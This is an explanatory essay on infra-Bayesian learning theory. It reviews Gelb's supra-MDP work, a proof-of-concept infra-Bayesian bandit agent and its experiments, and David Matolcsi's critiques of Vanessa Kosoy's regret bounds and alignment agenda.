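Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence of posts, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, sets out the theory that a fuller extension to reinforcement learning would use. Gelb defines learnability for hypotheses built from credal sets and then discusses "crisp supra-MDPs". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a crisp supra-MDP, each state and action leads to a credal set of possible next-state distributions.

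This lets an agent merge many detailed states into one coarse state and leave the details of how they change unspecified, while keeping a guarantee about its performance in the original environment. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm that computes an optimal policy over a finite number of steps. It also shows that in an endless process where later rewards count for less, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step. These results concern planning with a known hypothesis. For learning an unknown hypothesis, Gelb reviews existing regret bounds, so the sequence makes Kosoy's reinforcement learning question more precise but doesn't answer it.

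The last part goes beyond crisp credal sets to cover repeated problems with predictors, including Newcomb's problem. Gelb explains when an optimal policy in the infra-Bayesian model is also optimal in the original problem. That helps justify the more general hypotheses, but showing how quickly an agent could learn them would still require a regret bound.

### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. It stores the corner points of its set of hypotheses, including the offsets that track rewards from branches that did not happen, and picks the policy with the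 best worst case. The update creates no new corner points, which keeps the calculation manageable.

As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. They then tested a bandit in which the first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm pulls that arm and may average only 0.3. However, a uniform prior would also favour the second arm, and neither agent learns anything in this test.

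In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 1 dollar and the closed box holds either 10 dollars or nothing. Taking only the closed box is better when the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switches to that choice at that point. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the problem tests decision-making, not learning.

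The most informative experiment has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, but it uses ordinary Bayesian updating to learn which arm pays more often. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that started with either an accurate or a badly wrong probability of risk. The table shows the results for the Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

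| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is wrong about the risk, but no better than one that is right. A second Bayesian agent, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, did almost as badly with the wrong prior, with a median regret of 595.2. Caution increases regret when nearly all worlds are safe. The better arm's reward is 0.4 higher per pull, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times. The percentiles leave out the rare risky worlds, but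 including them wouldn't change the comparison, because they would add less than 10 to the Bayesian agent's average regret even if it lost 960 in each.

These experiments show that an infra-Bayesian agent can be implemented and that its caution can help. They do not add a learning guarantee because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. Kosoy asked about efficient algorithms with low regret, so a small implementation without low regret doesn't answer her question.

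### What publication adds

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received its version of the thesis in November 2024 and published it in July 2025, after peer review and a revision in April. Appel and Kosoy published their paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. Aryal and colleagues described their implementation in a workshop paper at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. The first two publications matter most here because they mean that specialists in learning theory found the theorems credible and worth publishing.

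Peer review makes a serious error less likely, but reviewers may not have checked every step of a 75-page article. The article also cites the thesis for the proofs that S and R are necessary. The reviewers had no reason to assess whether the theory will help with AI alignment, because the article presents its results as a contribution to bandit theory.

Kosoy also sought academic recognition to recruit researchers from outside the online communities where her programme was known. She gave this reason in the comments on *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, after a reader asked why she had bothered with a master's degree when she could already get funding for her research. She added that she would have done the thesis work anyway. Many qualified people on an academic career path would hesitate to join an unknown institute led by someone without a PhD, and a faculty position would let her supervise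 graduate students. Another commenter argued that AI safety researchers often underestimate these benefits, and that good work gets less criticism and attracts fewer collaborators when it stays outside academic journals.

Kosoy said at the time that it wasn't yet obvious whether the effort would pay off. Her LessWrong profile now lists her as a PhD student at the Technion in Israel and describes her doctoral research and her work on the agenda as "one and the same".

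## The case that progress is weak or slow, and where the two sides differ

The most detailed criticism of infra-Bayesianism came from David Matolcsi, who had studied it under Kosoy. Trained in pure mathematics, he spent three and a half months on the theory as a research fellow and posted two assessments on 28 February 2023, more than a year before the thesis appeared. In the technical one, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he examined what the theory could prove about an agent with no exact model of its environment. He found the guarantees "pretty weak", but thought it plausible that the theory was bringing an answer closer.

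### Guarantees that permit foolish behaviour

Suppose an agent has a good action with loss 0 and a bad action with loss 1, whatever it observes. All its hypotheses are ordinary bandits. It follows a foolish policy of playing the bad action as long as the observations alternate strictly between 0 and 1, then switching permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the agent plays the bad action only twice on average. The policy has low regret under every hypothesis, yet in a world where the observations always alternate, the agent plays the bad action forever.

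Matolcsi showed that low robust regret doesn't exclude this policy either. Suppose each observation of 1 also adds 3 to the agent's loss. An adversary who can choose every observation does the most damage by always showing 1, for a loss of 3 per round. If the observations alternate, the agent loses only 2.5 per round on average, 1.5 from the observations and 1 from the bad action. The policy never does worse than the worst case, so it has no robust regret under this hypothesis. But when the observations alternate, the agent could have lost only 1.5 per round by avoiding the bad action.

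A better hypothesis can remove such a flaw without describing the world exactly. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observation is 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and 0 in the other rounds. The foolish agent plays the bad action as long as it sees this pattern. Suppose the agent also has the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and the rest can be anything. With the same loss function as before, the agent loses 2 per round against an adversary who shows 1 whenever this hypothesis allows. The adversary can exploit the flaw by producing the square-free pattern instead, and the agent then loses about 2.8 per round. The flaw now causes regret, so no policy with low regret under this hypothesis can have it.

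Matolcsi thought the theory's main hope was that a manageable set of rough laws might approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet. But he suspected that the laws would have to be very numerous and detailed, and nobody had shown that they would fit inside a realistic agent.

Matolcsi also questioned how far the theory improves on the best Bayesian alternative. In infra-Bayesianism's standard example, the even bits of a sequence are all 0 and the odd bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that favours sequences with short programs, learns to predict the even bits. Matolcsi thought that something so obvious to people "shouldn't be a hard theorem", and nobody knew whether the result still holds if the even bits are 0 only most of the time. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, whereas an infra-Bayesian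 agent can use the pattern in the even bits itself as a hypothesis.

### What the later results answer

In his less technical assessment, Matolcsi complained that the theory had many definitions and surprisingly few results. He called the output impressive for two people working a few years, but saw little evidence that newcomers should choose this framework over developing their own. He hoped someone would check in a year or two whether there were more results, better performance guarantees, and a solution to a problem called the monotonicity principle.

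The thesis and the 2025 theory of Appel and Kosoy supply learning rates that were not public when Matolcsi wrote. These results don't remove his objection to the guarantees, because they are the same kind of robust regret bound that the foolish policy satisfies. He already knew that Kosoy had regret bounds for bandits in an unpublished paper, and he noted that the exact rates made no difference to his examples.

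In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, an agent values the computations that the universe runs. Under the monotonicity principle, it can't give any computation a negative value. Matolcsi pointed out that such an agent would accept the creation of a hell in exchange for an ice cream, since the ice cream has positive value and the torment counts as zero. Kosoy's main alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, uses physicalism to build an AI that learns and acts on its user's values. The bandit theorems don't address the monotonicity problem. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, written around the end of 2024, Kosoy called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue with the framework" and reported a proposed solution. LessWrong's index of posts on infra-Bayesianism includes one by Marcus Ogren, from April 2025, on a non-monotonic version.

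Matolcsi's reference to the unpublished paper also shows that Kosoy had bandit bounds by February 2023 at the latest. In a forum comment from before the thesis, she announced both the $\sqrt{N}$ bound and the logarithmic bound for affine credal sets. She posted the proofs in May 2024, at least 14 months after finding the results. The journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* then took only eight months from submission to publication. Publication dates therefore understate how fast Kosoy found the theorem, but other researchers could not check or build on the full proof until she released it.

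### Is worst-case regret the right target?

The sharpest exchange between Matolcsi and Kosoy concerned an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Its hypotheses don't cover the rest of its life, where it prepares for the worst. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, two events it values more than an unburnt hand. It is now doing better than its guarantee, so it can touch the stove and still have no regret.

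Kosoy replied in the comments on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that touching the stove may be exploration, which every learner needs, and that early chemists' experiments may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished learning about the stove, and that a change in the weather shouldn't undo what it had learned. Kosoy granted that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out the behaviour. But she argued that a natural algorithm would avoid it, because an algorithm like UCB chooses actions that are optimal under hypotheses that still look plausible, and touching the stove wouldn't be optimal under any of those. IUCB supports her reply to some extent, since it pulls only arms that are optimal under a hypothesis it has not discarded. However, this protection comes from the algorithm's design, and the regret bound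 would hold equally for an algorithm without it.

Kosoy then suggested a stricter standard, under which an agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when the environment contains a little random noise, but she withdrew the idea in a follow-up comment. In her counterexample, observation p carries no loss and q a loss of 1, while action a carries no loss and b a loss of 0.1. Under a hypothesis that assumes nothing about observations, always playing a is the only policy that meets the standard. But playing b may produce p, in which case accepting a loss of 0.1 avoids a loss of 1. The vague hypothesis and the more specific one are then both true, but they require different policies. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out some hidden benefit.

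A possible repair is to add hypotheses that limit bad luck, such as that losses from events unrelated to the stove average at most 1 per day. Matolcsi objected that an average needs a time frame. If bad events come in longer and longer runs, they eventually exceed the limit over any fixed time frame. An average over the agent's whole life would allow hypotheses that take too long to test. For example, an agent would have to spend half its life burning its hand to find out whether the stove then starts turning things to gold. The thesis doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the adversary to satisfy the equations in every round, not just in the long run.

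A more basic objection to maximin is also that an agent that plans for the worst might spend its time on farewells if it can't rule out a meteor that would kill everyone. A defender of the theory replied that the agent's actions make little difference if the meteor strikes, so its choice will depend mainly on the hypotheses under which they do matter. That reply depends on whether the agent treats the meteor as a separate hypothesis, because the meteor would still be the worst case in a single credal set that included it. In her review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mentioned a conjecture that maximin follows from a set of axioms. She thought a proof would go a long way towards settling whether maximin is the correct rule.

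### Will bandit results carry over to a world with lasting consequences?

Matolcsi reported a theorem of Kosoy's about hypotheses with finitely many states, some of which the agent can't observe. Under this theorem, an agent can learn any class of such hypotheses if it can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. The theorem gives no learning rate, but Tian and colleagues, and later Appel and Kosoy, proved rates for repeated episodes with a limited number of states.

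Lasting state can make learning very slow even if every mistake is reversible. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a password terminal that works like the combination lock discussed earlier, but without an opponent. The environment is simple to describe and the agent can always start again, but it still has to guess the password. A learning guarantee therefore can't depend only on how simple the environment is, so a general theory needs some further assumption about the environment's structure.

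Irreversible mistakes are harder still, and Kosoy and her critics largely agree on this. Matolcsi considered the handling of such mistakes the most serious weakness of existing models of intelligent agents, and noted that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to address it. Kosoy observes that other agents make the problem worse because they remember what the agent did. When irreversible mistakes are possible, even approximating the best policy for a few fully predictable environments is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution.

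Kosoy proposes several ways forward. In one, an agent would begin with actions it knows to be safe and use them to discover others. Its performance guarantee would compare it only with policies that use actions it could have discovered safely. In another, the agent would learn by running programs internally. Most programs do no lasting harm, so it could experiment with them freely and use what it learns to plan in a dangerous outside world. Around the end of 2024, Kosoy called the second approach increasingly important but said it had yet to be analyzed in depth. The regret bounds proved so far don't show that either approach works.

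### Do efficient algorithms exist?

Kosoy listed the computational complexity of her bandit problem as an open question in April 2023, and it was still open more than two years later. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, she attributed the lack of an answer to inattention. This is reasonable because ordinary linear bandits have efficient algorithms, but it remains untested, since Appel and Kosoy left the question aside too.

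The larger dispute is over whether an agent can have hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world and simple enough to compute with. Matolcsi doubted it. Kosoy replied that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost works, and that it fails only because P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. She thought a slightly different prior might avoid this problem. She also pointed to deep learning, where simple algorithms succeed across many domains, as a sign that a rich and tractable prior exists.

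That is evidence that some kind of efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show that an agent can efficiently learn infra-Bayesian hypotheses with a guarantee. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal" language that builds large models from smaller parts. In one candidate, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the model's description. When she published *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, regret bounds for learning such models were still future work. In a later review, she reported interesting preliminary results but described the overall problem as "still very much open".

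### Will the theory apply to deep learning?

Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be collections of heuristics, far from any mathematical ideal. He compared them to Napoleon, who had goals and beliefs and sometimes prepared for the worst. He argued that a precise theory of infra-Bayesian agents would hardly have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen. But Matolcsi acknowledged that ideal models can be useful when real systems come close to them. For example, perfect play in chess is impossible to compute in practice, but the concept still lets people predict that a strong player will avoid a simple checkmate.

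In an online discussion in the spring of 2025, a commenter argued that an infra-Bayesian competitor to large language models would probably be a change to their training that made them more cautious. The commenter expected few of the theorems to carry over, leaving mostly a general pessimism about uncertainty, and doubted that learning results for environments without traps were relevant to making a language model agent safe. Another participant replied that a system could learn a model of the world separately from choosing actions, which might be more transparent and closer to the theory, but called this very speculative.

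Kosoy rejected the premise. She doesn't usually see making language model agents safer as a viable route to aligned AI, and believes researchers need a theory of agents before they can judge which route is best. She also declined to discuss practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information could be dangerous.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves more room for a connection to deep learning. Kosoy considers it plausible that transformers, the networks behind language models, already learn with something like the prior she is looking for. She gives the theory of deep learning a low priority because many academics already work on it and breakthroughs could make AI more capable. Her final design may or may not resemble deep learning. The regret bounds don't help decide whether she or Matolcsi is right, since they apply to algorithms that work with explicit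 hypotheses. Her caution about publishing also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a practical route exists.

### Can it arrive in time?

In April 2023 Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that she was "fairly optimistic" that her programme would lead to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She thought progress was good for the number of hours people had spent on it, but acknowledged that most of the work lay ahead. She ended with "See you all in 2028", with the footnote "I hope...".

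Much of Kosoy's plan remained to be done. Researchers would first develop a theory of agents that solves five broad problems, including learning without realizability and computing with limited resources. They would then turn Physicalist Superimitation, which was still an informal idea in 2023, into a toy model, and then into a model that someone could conceivably build, at least if all other AI development stopped for a century. They would build the real system only after further work on realistic assumptions. The regret bounds advance the theory of agents, which is the earliest part of the plan.

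Matolcsi expected that opaque training methods would produce transformative AI before anyone devised a method that people understood. The sceptical commenter in the 2025 discussion agreed with Kosoy that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agents, but doubted that anyone could complete one soon. Kosoy clarified that a complete theory need not answer every question. Information theory is complete in her sense because engineers can use it to design communication systems, and complexity theory comes close even though many of its central conjectures remain unproved.

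Kosoy also thought that no method was likely to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe noticeably within two years, but that humanity more likely than not had over 15 years. Her case for the agenda depends heavily on the second estimate. A critic who expects transformative AI much sooner can accept every theorem and still conclude that the programme will be too late.

Kosoy has tried to speed up progress by recruiting. Pages linked to the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) include video lectures from October 2024 and calls for people to work under her mentorship in February 2025 and January 2026. In her review around the end of 2024, she still described the number of competent researchers as the bottleneck and said there were more problems ready to work on than people to solve them.

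Automated research could change that. Another reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* called the programme underrated and suggested that Kosoy's open problems might be among the main ones for large numbers of AI researchers to solve. A different reviewer preferred agendas that rely on automating research and thought that safety theory based on idealised agents was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk. Automation would probably help soonest with questions that are already stated precisely, such as whether robust linear bandits have an efficient algorithm. Its effect is harder to predict where researchers still disagree about what to prove, as they do about the hot stove.
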